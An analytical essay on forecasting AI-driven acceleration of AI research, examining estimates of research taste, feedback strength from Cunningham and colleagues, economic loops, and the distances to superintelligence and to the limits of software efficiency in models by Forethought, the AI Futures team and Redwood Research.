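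Experimental results are a better standard for research taste than agreement with experts. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) took pairs of research ideas from published papers and asked human experts and AI systems to predict which idea had performed better on a set of benchmarks. On pairs from natural language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, while an AI system trained for the task was right 64.4% of the time. Frontier models without that training did no better than chance on the full test. In this narrow part of research taste, a trained AI had already passed the experts in 2025, and a benchmark based on agreement with those experts would not have shown it.

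The choice of m depends partly on how AIs are trained. A reply to *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* proposed training AIs to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, more than any human could study, and then running only those with uncertain results worth knowing. If that works, taste could rise quickly with little change in effective compute, and estimates of m from past progress would be too low.

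Better prediction may save fewer experiments than its accuracy suggests. If one of two methods works and a company tries them in turn, it needs 1.5 tests on average when it chooses the order at random, 1.36 when it tries the working one first 64% of the time, and 1 with perfect taste. Perfect taste would raise the value of each test by only half here. The gain could be much larger when a researcher has thousands of possible experiments to choose from, which is closer to real research but harder to test.

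To measure T directly, a company could give human and AI researchers the same compute and the same coding agents, let each group choose its experiments, and record how many experiments it needs to reach a given improvement. If the best human team needs twice as many as the AI, the AI has twice the team's taste on that problem. *TasteVal* already uses part of this design, with a fixed compute budget and a separate agent to run the experiments. Repeating the comparison with successive generations of AI would give an estimate of m, and the company could start while AIs are still within the human range.

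Luck would make the estimate noisy. Suppose one standard deviation of luck changes a project's result by a factor of 2.7. The company would then need about 340 projects with each of two AIs one OOM apart to distinguish growth of 1.8 times per OOM, where the loop slows, from growth of 2.1 times, where it starts to accelerate. If the AIs were two OOMs apart, about 85 projects each would be enough. AI labour makes it conceivable to run that many small projects lasting a few days. Kwa thinks the best researchers matter most for choices of direction that take a year to pay off, and those would take far more resources to test.

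## Estimating how strongly better AI speeds up AI research

Taste is only one way a better AI could speed up research. It could also write code faster, or catch a mistake before it ruins an experiment. A modeller who can't measure each of these effects separately can ask how much total research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues build their test for self-sustaining acceleration around that question. The test has three terms, which must multiply to more than 1:

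return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves by 1%. AI becomes more capable and contributes more research effort, which improves efficiency again. If that second improvement is larger than 1%, each round of improvement is larger than the one before.

In the Forethought model, the return to research is λ/β. As explained earlier, the model's r, which equals λα/β, corresponds to the product of all three terms. The other two terms therefore multiply to α when software is measured in Forethought's unit.

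If a modeller measures efficiency by training compute instead, Forethought's assumptions imply a larger product. Each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of AI labour, and α is 0.5, so the other two terms multiply to 1. This applies to a company where AI does all the research. The product should be smaller at a company where people still do much of the research, because a better AI improves only part of the workforce.

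### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Across models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 (the number e) is associated with a score about 6.5 points higher, and multiplying it by ten with a score about 15 points higher. They assume that an increase in algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as the same proportional increase in compute.

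They define capability as e^ECI, so that one ECI point is one logarithmic unit. If x is the response of research effort to capability, the condition becomes

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 1/6.5 = 0.154

Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% (closer to 17% if the logarithm is converted exactly). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research effort by that much.

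To get the observed value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not established that AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview reported a fourfold gain in productivity.

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% a point

Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives a feedback strength of 0.56. For the feedback strength to reach 1, research effort would have had to grow about 12-fold over the same 16 points, instead of fourfold.

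A strength of 0.56 still makes a large difference. If the elasticities stay constant, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. With steady growth in staff and compute, algorithmic progress would eventually run 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop. At a strength of 0.9, it would run ten times as fast. Reporting only whether the strength is above 1 leaves out these differences. METR (2026) made a related criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, saying that its argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

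### How much of the 9% to believe

Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for the middle term and think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% per point, which gives a strength of 0.28.

The uplift also applies to tasks that people do, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. If labour is a third of research spending and the Cobb-Douglas form holds, making staff four times as productive raises total research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. With this adjustment, the response falls to 3% per point and the strength to 0.19.

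The fourfold gain also combines the effect of better AI with the effect of running more of it. The middle term is supposed to measure the effect of higher capability when the compute spent on running AI stays fixed. Companies ran far more AI for their own research in 2026 than in early 2025, so part of the gain came from the extra compute.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to calculate the middle term without a survey. They write effective AI labour as K × C^γ, where K is the inference compute used for research, C is capability, and γ (gamma) measures how much capability is worth compared with quantity. If companies minimise their costs, the middle term equals γ multiplied by inference's share of research spending. A 2023 study of the trade-off between training and inference compute implies that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3.

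This calculation makes the threshold look much further away. At γ = 0.3, reaching 0.154 would require spending just over half of the research budget on inference, and at γ = 0.15 even the entire budget would not be enough. If inference's share were 5%, each ECI point would add only 0.8% to 1.5% to research effort. But the estimate of γ is old and combines two studies of different tasks. Spending shares also reflect what managers believed AI was worth when they set their budgets, so they will understate its contribution if AI improves faster than budgets adjust.

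Every correction so far except the last lowers the estimate. The return to research could raise it, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. In the table, research effort still grows threefold a year and the last term stays at 6.5.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Return to research | Response needed per ECI point | Strength if uplift was fourfold | Strength if uplift was twofold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
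| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

With tenfold progress and a fourfold uplift, the loop would already have been strong enough, but a tenfold rate doesn't fit a slope of 6.5. At that slope, algorithms would add 15 points a year to the index, and fourfold yearly growth in training compute would add another nine. The two Claude models came out more than a year apart and differ by only 16 points. Tenfold progress would fit that gap only if the slope were 4.3 or less, which would bring the strength back below 0.8. A modeller who changes one of these inputs therefore has to re-estimate the others.

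It seems fairly safe to conclude that the average strength over this period was below 1, but we can infer much less from this about the strength at the end of the period.

### Two paths with the same average

The response of research effort could have been 8.7% at every point from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, or it could have risen steadily from zero to 17.3%. Both paths give a fourfold gain over 16 points, so an analyst who knows only the start and the end can't tell them apart. In the table, bottlenecks reduce the response to zero over the next 16 points on the constant path, while on the rising path it stays at 17.3%.

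| ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Steady path: research effort | Steady path: strength | Rising path: research effort | Rising path: strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| 16 (Opus 4.8) | 4 | 0.56 | 4 | 1.13 |
| 24 | 6.7 | 0.28 | 16 | 1.13 |
| 32 | 8 | 0 | 64 | 1.13 |

On the rising path, the loop passed the threshold about two points before Opus 4.8, so the 9% average doesn't rule out that self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

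A measurement taken halfway along would separate the two paths if it were precise enough to tell a twofold gain from a 1.4-fold one. METR's survey result spans that same range, so self-reports are too imprecise to tell them apart.

Another approach is to forecast how quickly AI will take over research tasks, instead of measuring how much it helps today. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete. In a set of 96 software and research tasks, each doubling of the length AI can handle would automate about 60% of the work that previously only people could do, because long tasks are rare. The paper derives two returns from its model, and both must exceed 1. If AI learns new tasks too slowly, the tasks still left to people limit progress, and if it becomes efficient too slowly, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and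 more tasks.

The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. These estimates describe the long run, when AI does nearly all the tasks, so a value slightly above 1 is compatible with a strength of 0.56 today. They also depend on AI research having the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's test set. Real research may contain more projects that take months, in which case AI would take over the work more slowly.

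### Accelerations that stay narrow or stall

For the loop to work, AI only has to be good at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues separate this narrow capability from the broad capabilities that matter to the economy, and only the narrow one appears in the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving them fast enough.

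Suppose each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency speeds up new algorithmic improvements by 1.1% in total. Suppose also that each 1% rise makes broad capabilities 0.2% less responsive to further gains, perhaps because data for other kinds of work is scarce. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth slows down even as algorithmic progress accelerates. Progress might be extremely fast in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but ordinary in other fields.

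This separation may not last, because a narrow system could discover a method that lets AI learn much more from each example, which would help with almost everything. A takeoff model that treats capability as a single number cannot represent the separation or its end. The calibration has the same limitation, since the ECI measures general capability. If companies train AI specifically for research, research effort could rise a lot without much change in the index.

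An acceleration can also stall because AI helps with only some algorithms, as in the earlier example of two necessary processes that each use half of the training compute. A 1% improvement in the process that AI can work on raises overall efficiency by 0.5% at first. After a tenfold improvement, that process uses 9% of the compute still needed, so another 1% adds 0.09%. If the loop's strength started at 1.5, it would fall to 1 once the process had doubled in efficiency, and to 0.27 after the tenfold improvement. Overall progress would start to slow before the doubling, because each improvement in the process also adds less to overall efficiency.

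Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely help with some parts of model training more than others, and they expect growth spurts like this one as a result. A modeller could look for a spurt by recording which algorithms AI improves and how much compute the other processes use. If AI mostly improves a process that already uses little compute, rapid discovery is weak evidence about future progress.

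They also describe another loop that could push the total above 1 even if the main loop falls short. Better inference algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can improve both training and inference. METR's evidence suggests that this effect is weak at present. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors to this task cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. METR drew the agents' curve from a single run, and newer agents may keep making progress for longer.

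### Loops that run through revenue

All of this holds compute fixed. In practice, better AI brings in money, which buys chips. Adding these economic loops requires five more elasticities, including the response of output to capability. "Output" can mean a country's GDP or a single company's revenue, and the answer depends heavily on which the modeller uses.

A main loop of 0.56 falls 0.44 short of 1. Suppose one more ECI point raises an AI company's budget by 1%, and its compute grows in proportion. In the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive, the extra training compute adds 0.065 to the total, and the extra research compute adds about 0.043 if compute makes up two-thirds of research spending. Leaving out data, the budget would have to grow by about 4% per ECI point to close the gap.

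AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples and training compute grows fourfold each year, the slope of 6.5 implies a gain of about 16 ECI points a year, so revenue has grown by about 7% per ECI point. A company could already be in an accelerating loop if better AI caused most of that growth and chip prices hold steady. Neither condition is certain, and investors rather than customers fund much of the spending.

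For the economy as a whole, the figure is far below 4%. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, respondents expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over three years, or less than 0.02% per ECI point. Companies can grow much faster than the economy while they are small, but a feedback loop that depends on their budgets must weaken once they make up a large part of the economy.

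*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the wider economy. In the model, discoveries in one research sector make other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI fully automates software research and automates 5% of other sectors. Growth reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the model's equations becomes infinite.

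Both levels of automation are assumptions, so the simulation provides no evidence of when AI will reach them. Full automation of software research is a very large assumption for a company whose staff still choose and check most experiments, and the six years are only the time the rest takes after that. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as automation advances fast enough, so the speed of automation is the input that needs evidence.

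A strength above 1 also doesn't guarantee a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) gives the example of a technology A that improves at a rate of A × log A. The total response of improvements to A is then 1 + 1/ln A, which falls towards 1 but always stays above it. A always grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite.

Ord argues that takeoff models neglect generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. In economists' equations, an improvement usually speeds up research immediately. But if every new model takes at least three months to train, growth can't reach a singularity, even if each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last. To predict dates as well as whether progress accelerates, a modeller needs to estimate the generation time and how far it could fall.

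### What the AI companies reported in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues count the 100-fold rise in coding inference's share of OpenAI's research compute as evidence for acceleration, because it suggests that AI has become much more valuable in research. But no share can exceed 100%, so coding inference must have started at 1% of research compute or less. Its share could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%.

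In the spending-share calculation, with γ at 0.3 and compute at two-thirds of research spending, a share of 50% implies that each ECI point raises research effort by 10%, while a share of 1% implies 0.2%. OpenAI would have to publish the level of the share before anyone could use its growth rate.

The same figure could also lower the estimated strength. If inference now takes 5% of research spending, its 100-fold growth in six months raises the growth rate of total research effort from about 1.1 to 1.5 a year in logarithmic terms. Unless algorithmic progress has also sped up, the estimated return to research falls from 1 to about 0.73.

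Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* for an eightfold rise in the lines of code merged per engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code doesn't mean proportionally more research, though. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people's capacity to review code has become the constraint at Anthropic. Such a bottleneck would put a company on the steady path and then gradually weaken the response.

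In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings made with its own models. If staff no longer spent any time on the tasks Claude led, and nothing else became faster, each person would get about 1.35 times as much done. A fourfold gain would also require large time savings on the other 74% of the work. Even so, the rise since February is the clearest sign that research speed's response to better AI is not constant.

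Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, according to its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. With Forethought's crowding exponent of 0.6, quadrupling total research effort would have raised the pace about 2.3 times. The finding therefore supports the view that total effort rose less than fourfold, although problems getting harder over the same period could hide part of a real increase.

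The doubling test is weaker evidence of whether the loop is above the threshold, because it measures how much faster progress has become, while feedback strength depends on how much the next improvement will add. A loop whose strength had just passed 1 might not have doubled the pace of progress yet, and a large one-off gain could double the pace while the strength stayed well below 1.

### The data that would settle more of it

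*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would like companies to publish, and their main requests are below.

| Data requested | What it would help to estimate | What is public now |
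|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Uncertain outside estimates |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and inference, over time | Return to research; response of effort to capability | Total staff and some compute spending, but nothing on inference for research |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Growth in research effort | Estimates of compute spending for several companies, without a series over time |
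| Randomised trials of how much extra capability raises productivity | Response of effort to capability | Mostly self-reports |
| Results and costs of AI, human and mixed teams on real training problems | Response of effort to capability | Benchmark scores |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales of training | Response of capability to efficiency | Estimates for pretraining only |
| Revenue, spending on data, and how capability affects the cost of finance | Economic loops | Infrequent revenue figures and very little on data |

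They also ask for the share of technical advances that AI produces, and for interviews in which staff describe where AI falls short. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose some overlapping measures, such as capital's share of research spending and how researchers divide their time. They want both companies and outside organisations to track these measures, and governments to support the work.

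Anthropic's release of its 26% figure left out the detail that would have made it useful. The company sorted its research work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one, but it published only the overall shares. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, dated 27 October 2026, required data on which research tasks AI could do and how long they took people, so it had to rely on METR's test tasks instead. If Anthropic published each category's rating and typical task length at two dates, outsiders could check whether AI is taking over long tasks as quickly as METR's trend implies.

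## Estimating the distance to superintelligence and to the limits of software

A modeller can use feedback strength to work out whether progress speeds up, but needs two distances as well to work out how far it will go. People often confuse these distances, which both start from AI that matches human researchers. The distance to superintelligence ends at a chosen level of ability far above those researchers, while the distance to the limits ends where neither humans nor AI can make software any more efficient.

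Changing the assumed distance to superintelligence changes the forecast date of its arrival, but not how fast AI improves along the way. The distance to the limits of software does affect that speed, because returns to research fall as software approaches those limits. Limits that are too close can also put superintelligence out of reach. The AI 2027 supplement sets capability targets but no explicit limit on software. Forethought's model has a limit but no target, so its results are the number of years of ordinary progress that happen in one year.

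The distance to superintelligence has a forerunner in Davidson's 2023 model, which includes the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of human work and AI that can do all of it. People already do all the work covered by that gap, but there are no examples of superintelligence, so modellers have had to estimate the distance to it from differences between people.

### Counting the years people would need

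Kokotajlo and Lifland measure distance in human-only time, or how long a fixed number of researchers would need without AI's help.

They estimate the gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher by considering several cases. They give a 15% chance that there is no gap because the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. They give a 25% chance that the coder lacks skills that new training environments could teach without extra compute, which they think would take people about two years to fix. They split the remaining 60% evenly between a need for environments that use much more compute and a scientific obstacle, such as an architecture that learns too slowly from data, and guess about five years for each. Their precedent for the scientific obstacle is game-playing AI, where they say researchers took about a decade to get from AlphaGo to the much more data-efficient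 EfficientZero. It was closer to six years.

The modellers have no such cases to reason from above the level of the best human, so they use a formula. They assume that each doubling of all the research done so far multiplies the value of an AI's labour by the same factor. They guess that automating the median researcher at an AI company takes ten years' worth of research at the 2025 rate, and that matching the company's best researcher takes five more, so the total grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 to 15 years' worth.

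Their next milestone is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. Lead here means the number of times the value of labour doubles. Reaching this milestone must multiply the total by 1.5 twice more, from 15 to about 34, which takes 19 years. They guess that superintelligence at every cognitive task is another one and a half jumps of that size away, or about 80 more years. (Their simulation, which treats the inputs as uncertain, gives a median of 95.)

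AI then shortens this time by speeding up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the speed-up at 25-fold at the level of the best human, 250-fold at the next milestone and 2,000-fold at superintelligence. The table applies their formula and speed-ups to different values of the five-year guess, for which they give an 80% range of 1 to 25 years.

| Human-only years from median to best researcher | From best researcher to superintelligent researcher | From there to superintelligence | Calendar time for both steps |
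|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 years | 4.4 years | 2 weeks |
| 5 | 19 years | 80 years | 5 months |
| 10 | 60 years | 560 years | 23 months |
| 25 | 394 years | 18,000 years | 36 years |

The formula magnifies any error in the guess, because it raises the ratio of 15 to 10 to a higher power at each step. The guess also implies a value of r, the returns to research, so someone who guesses human-only years because they seem easier to judge is still estimating r implicitly. If the best researchers speed up progress about fivefold compared with median ones, covering that gap in five years implies an r of about 4, and covering it in ten implies 2.3. Forethought's median for r is 1.2.

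Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch also estimated the step from the best researcher to a superintelligent one. They gave 11.5 human-only years, with a range of 1.75 to 27, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range goes up to 380. Yet the forecasters expected the step to take about a year of calendar time, compared with about four months for Kokotajlo and Lifland, so they must have expected much less help from AI.

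The method also has a conceptual problem, which Kokotajlo and Lifland raise themselves. Human civilisation might never make some of the discoveries that superintelligent AI makes. The human-only time for those discoveries would be infinite, and so would the AI's speed-up, and dividing one by the other gives no answer. They aren't sure how to handle this.

### Superintelligence as a multiple of a human gap

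The AI Futures Model also defines superintelligence as a multiple of a human gap, but it measures the gap in standard deviations (SDs) of human ability. It then simulates how long AI takes to cross the gap, so it doesn't need an estimate in human-only years. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile is 3.1 SDs above the median, and AI covers that distance in about 2.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. A superintelligent AI researcher must be twice that distance above the top human, so it is another 6.2 SDs and 4.6 OOMs away.

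This makes the distance explicit, and a reader can change it. But the multiple of two is a choice of definition, and nobody has shown that anything in particular happens at that level. The human gap also depends on which people the modeller compares, because the median employee at an AI company is far above the median of the profession. The model uses the company's staff to define a superintelligent AI researcher and whole professions to define superintelligence, so "twice the gap" refers to two different distances.

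### What a million-fold gain would buy

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt works in the other direction, starting with an amount of software progress and estimating what abilities it would provide. His median guess is that AI gains six OOMs of effective compute, a million-fold increase, in the first year after it fully automates AI research. He assumes that each OOM gives a company three times as many copies of its AI, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 SDs more capable.

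| | At full automation | Six OOMs later |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Total labour, in human equivalents | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Ability of each copy | about the 10th-best human AI researcher | about 6 SDs above the best human |

Greenblatt chose this split between number of copies, speed and ability as one that might be possible, and doesn't claim it is the best. A company could instead put more of the gain into ability and run fewer copies.

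His estimate also depends heavily on the comparison group. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median. At an AI company, he puts the median employee at 1.5 SDs and the best few researchers at 4.5, a gap of 3. Twice the gap is therefore 10 SDs for the profession but only 6 for the company, or 8.3 and 5 OOMs respectively at 1.2 SDs per OOM. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so the two definitions are more than three years of ordinary progress apart.

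Forethought uses Greenblatt's conversion to describe its own results. It says that after a million-fold gain, the AI would lead the top expert by about three times as much as the top expert leads the median one. Greenblatt's post supports a smaller multiple. Six SDs is 1.2 times the gap between the top and median expert in the profession and twice that gap at the company, and his most generous calculation gives 2.5 times.

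### What anchors the conversion above the human range

Greenblatt based his figure of 1.2 SDs per OOM on how quickly AI has moved through the range of human scores. On five exams, GPT-4 scored between 0.5 and 1.9 SDs higher than GPT-3.5, an average of 1.2, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. On programming and mathematics contests, the steps from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3 each raised scores by about 1 SD, and he thinks each was also about one OOM.

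Other comparisons give much larger numbers. In people, one SD of brain volume is a difference of about 12% and is associated with about 0.3 SDs of IQ. A tenfold increase in brain volume is about 20 such steps, which would be worth 6 SDs, or about 3 if a tenfold increase in compute makes the brain only about three times as large. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, suggests 2 to 4 SDs per OOM. The table shows the distance to superintelligence that each figure implies.

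| Basis for the conversion | SDs per OOM | OOMs to 6 SDs above the best human | OOMs to 10 SDs above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams and contests | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Greenblatt's estimate | 1.2 | 5 | 8.3 |
| AlphaGo Zero, upper figure | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Brain size and IQ, upper figure | 6 | 1 | 1.7 |

Redwood Research gives most weight to the exams and contests because they are about the kind of AI in question. That is sensible, but exam scores are weak evidence about research ability, and all of this evidence except Go comes from within the human range. The brain comparison has a further weakness, since people with larger brains may also have fewer harmful mutations, which would raise IQ independently of brain size.

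The shape of the curve above the best human matters as much as its slope. Greenblatt also considers a rule based on rank, in which each OOM improves an AI's position twentyfold, as if it moved from the 20th-best person to the best. An AI that already matches the best person becomes as good as the best person from 20 Earths, then from 400. After six OOMs, his AI researcher would be as good as the best person from about ten million Earths. That person is only about 2.4 SDs above the best on one Earth in a normal distribution, whereas the SD rule gives more than 6. The two rules are hard to distinguish within the upper part of the human range.

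Greenblatt prefers SDs because of Go. He thinks the best Go program that developers could build today is three to eight OOMs past the best human, and that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Under the rank rule, an AI would need about seven OOMs to reach that level. The example is good evidence against the rank rule if the true gap is three or four OOMs, but little evidence if it is eight. Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, so AI may be able to gain a larger lead over people in Go than in research.

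AI's record in research itself should be a better anchor than its record in exams, and it should become available just before anyone needs it. Suppose AI takes two years of ordinary progress to get from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few. At the same rate, five more years' worth of progress would take AI two and a half such gaps past the best. Greenblatt warns that modellers must correct for any help AI gave while it was closing the first gap. If AI had tripled the pace, one calendar year spent closing that gap would count as three years of ordinary progress, and five more years' worth would cover only 1.7 gaps. The calculation still assumes that the rate holds above the human range.

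### From automated researchers to human learning

Forethought estimates the distance to the limits of software using the human brain as an intermediate reference point. It first estimates how far the training of ASARA, its fully automated AI researcher, falls short of the efficiency of human learning, and then how far human learning falls short of the maximum possible efficiency.

The brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and 30 years is about a billion seconds, so a human lifetime of learning takes around 10^24 operations. Forethought supposes that a company trains ASARA with 10^28 operations, a tenth of what Epoch AI expects the largest developer to be able to use by the end of the decade. If ASARA is as good as a human expert per operation at runtime, its training is 10,000 times, or four OOMs, less efficient than a person's. Forethought widens this to between two and six OOMs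 because both numbers are uncertain.

This estimate implies that the more compute a company needs to train ASARA, the further its software is from human efficiency and the more room that software has to improve. If companies reach full automation early with an efficient method, their software has less room to improve. A modeller who varies the date or training compute of ASARA should therefore vary this distance too.

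The human figure also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any learning began. If evolution counts as training, human learning is less efficient than it looks and the gap is smaller. The genome limits how much evolution could pass on, and Forethought puts its capacity at no more than about a billion bits. But a billion bits of well-chosen design could still greatly reduce how much a person has to learn.

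### Seven possible gains over human learning

Forethought lists seven ways in which software could learn more efficiently than a person.

| Possible gain | Factor | OOMs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 | Scaling rule for language models |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | An expert spends at most eight hours a day on focused learning |
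| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Guess, from how much faster people learn from excellent teaching |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 | Guess: signals in the brain are slow, and each connection learns only from its neighbours |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Rough estimate that doubling compute is worth 30 IQ points |
| Better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Guess: evolution searches blindly and misses good designs |
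| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Guess: AIs could share their internal states instead of talking |

The largest gain depends on a rule from Chinchilla, a study of language models, which found that developers get the most from a fixed amount of compute when they use about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter. The brain has around 10^14 connections, which Forethought treats as parameters. Someone who takes in one piece of data a second for 30 years gets only about 10^9 pieces, or one for every 100,000 connections. By the Chinchilla rule, the brain is far too large for the data it learns from, and a smaller network with more data could do as well with much less compute. A proper calculation gives a saving of 4.5 OOMs.

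Taken literally, this means about 3 × 10^19 operations would be enough to match a lifetime of human learning. That is not much more than the larger version of the original transformer took to train in 2017. The claim is coherent, because it assumes the brain's learning algorithm, which may be much better than a transformer's. But it treats a second of sight, sound and touch as equal to one token of text, and assumes the brain improves with size and data at the same rates as a language model. Forethought accepts that the brain may scale in a completely different way, so its range starts at a factor of 10. Its weaker conclusion, that animals die too young to make full use of their brains, is easier to believe than any particular number.

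The estimate for human variation conflicts with Greenblatt's conversion. It assumes 30 IQ points per doubling of compute, so a gain of 100 points takes one OOM. But 100 points is 6.7 SDs, which would take 5.6 OOMs at Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM. A modeller who adopts his rate should therefore also raise the top of this row, which would add more than four OOMs to the high end of the total. A lower rate puts superintelligence more OOMs away, but it also means that any known improvement in ability is equivalent to more OOMs.

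The range for better learning algorithms is the least grounded. When a commenter on Forethought's post asked why its upper end was 30 and not 300 or three million, Davidson agreed that this row was essentially a catch-all for other possible improvements. He had added it because a reviewer pointed out that omitting it would bias the total downwards.

### Adding up the gains

The seven lowest factors multiply to about 4 OOMs, and the seven highest to about 14. Forethought lowered the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and because some gains might be counted in more than one row. Its final range is 4 to 10 OOMs above human learning, or 6 to 16 above ASARA.

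Forethought originally added the high ends, got 12, and cut that to 10. When a commenter pointed out that the correct total was 14, Davidson corrected the sum but kept the 10, so the 10 doesn't come from the sum.

Adding the low ends and the high ends separately also gives a misleading range. The total is 4 only if all seven gains are at their minimum, and 14 only if all are at their maximum. If each gain is drawn independently from a log-uniform distribution over its range, these extremes almost never occur.

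| Assumption | Centre | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Seven independent gains | 8.9 OOMs | 6.6 to 11.2 |
| Seven gains that are all high or all low together | 8.9 OOMs | 4.4 to 13.4 |
| Independent, without the gain from more data | 5.9 OOMs | 4.5 to 7.3 |
| Forethought's 4 to 10, with all values equally likely | 7 OOMs | 4.3 to 9.7 |

If the gains are independent, the total has about a one in four chance of exceeding 10 OOMs and less than a 2% chance of falling below 6. Forethought's range implies a one in three chance of falling below 6. The centre of that range is also about 2 OOMs lower than the centre of Forethought's own list.

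Double counting could justify the lower centre. Relevant data is one kind of better data, and a learning rule that updates the whole network at once counts as both freedom from physical constraints and a better algorithm. These overlaps would have to account for a factor of about 80 to bring the centre down from 9 to 7. That is possible, but they would also shrink the low estimates, and Forethought left the low end at 4.

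The gains are unlikely to be independent. Davidson got many of the figures by asking people how large each improvement might be, and someone who overestimates one probably overestimates others. If human learning is closer to the best possible than it looks, most of the seven estimates are too high at once. Shared errors don't move the centre of the range, but they make it almost as wide as the simple sums imply. Forethought's upper end of 10 is hard to defend without a large allowance for overlap, whether or not the gains are independent. A modeller who accepts the list should use a wider range or state how much overlap to subtract.

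The claim about data accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the independent case, and removing it lowers the central estimate by 3 OOMs. Better evidence on how brains improve with more experience would therefore narrow the range more than better evidence on any other row.

### Precedents for gains this large

Forethought admits that nobody has seen gains in training efficiency on this scale. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two OOMs in three years, and found no examples of much larger gains over any period. Even the 700-fold fall over seven years described earlier is less than three OOMs.

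These records are less damaging than they seem. They show how much less compute developers need to reach an old level of performance, and such savings run out because no method could train a useful model with almost no compute. The distance to the limits concerns how much better a model developers could train with the same compute. When a commenter made this point, Davidson agreed that it weakened the argument from history and said he knew of no data on improvement at fixed compute. Researchers could collect some by using today's methods to train the best model they can with GPT-2's compute, then estimating how much compute the methods of 2019 would have needed to match it.

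The same objection applies to the largest of the seven gains, though. The Chinchilla calculation shows how much less compute could match the brain, but Forethought treats the result as a measure of how much better a model could become.

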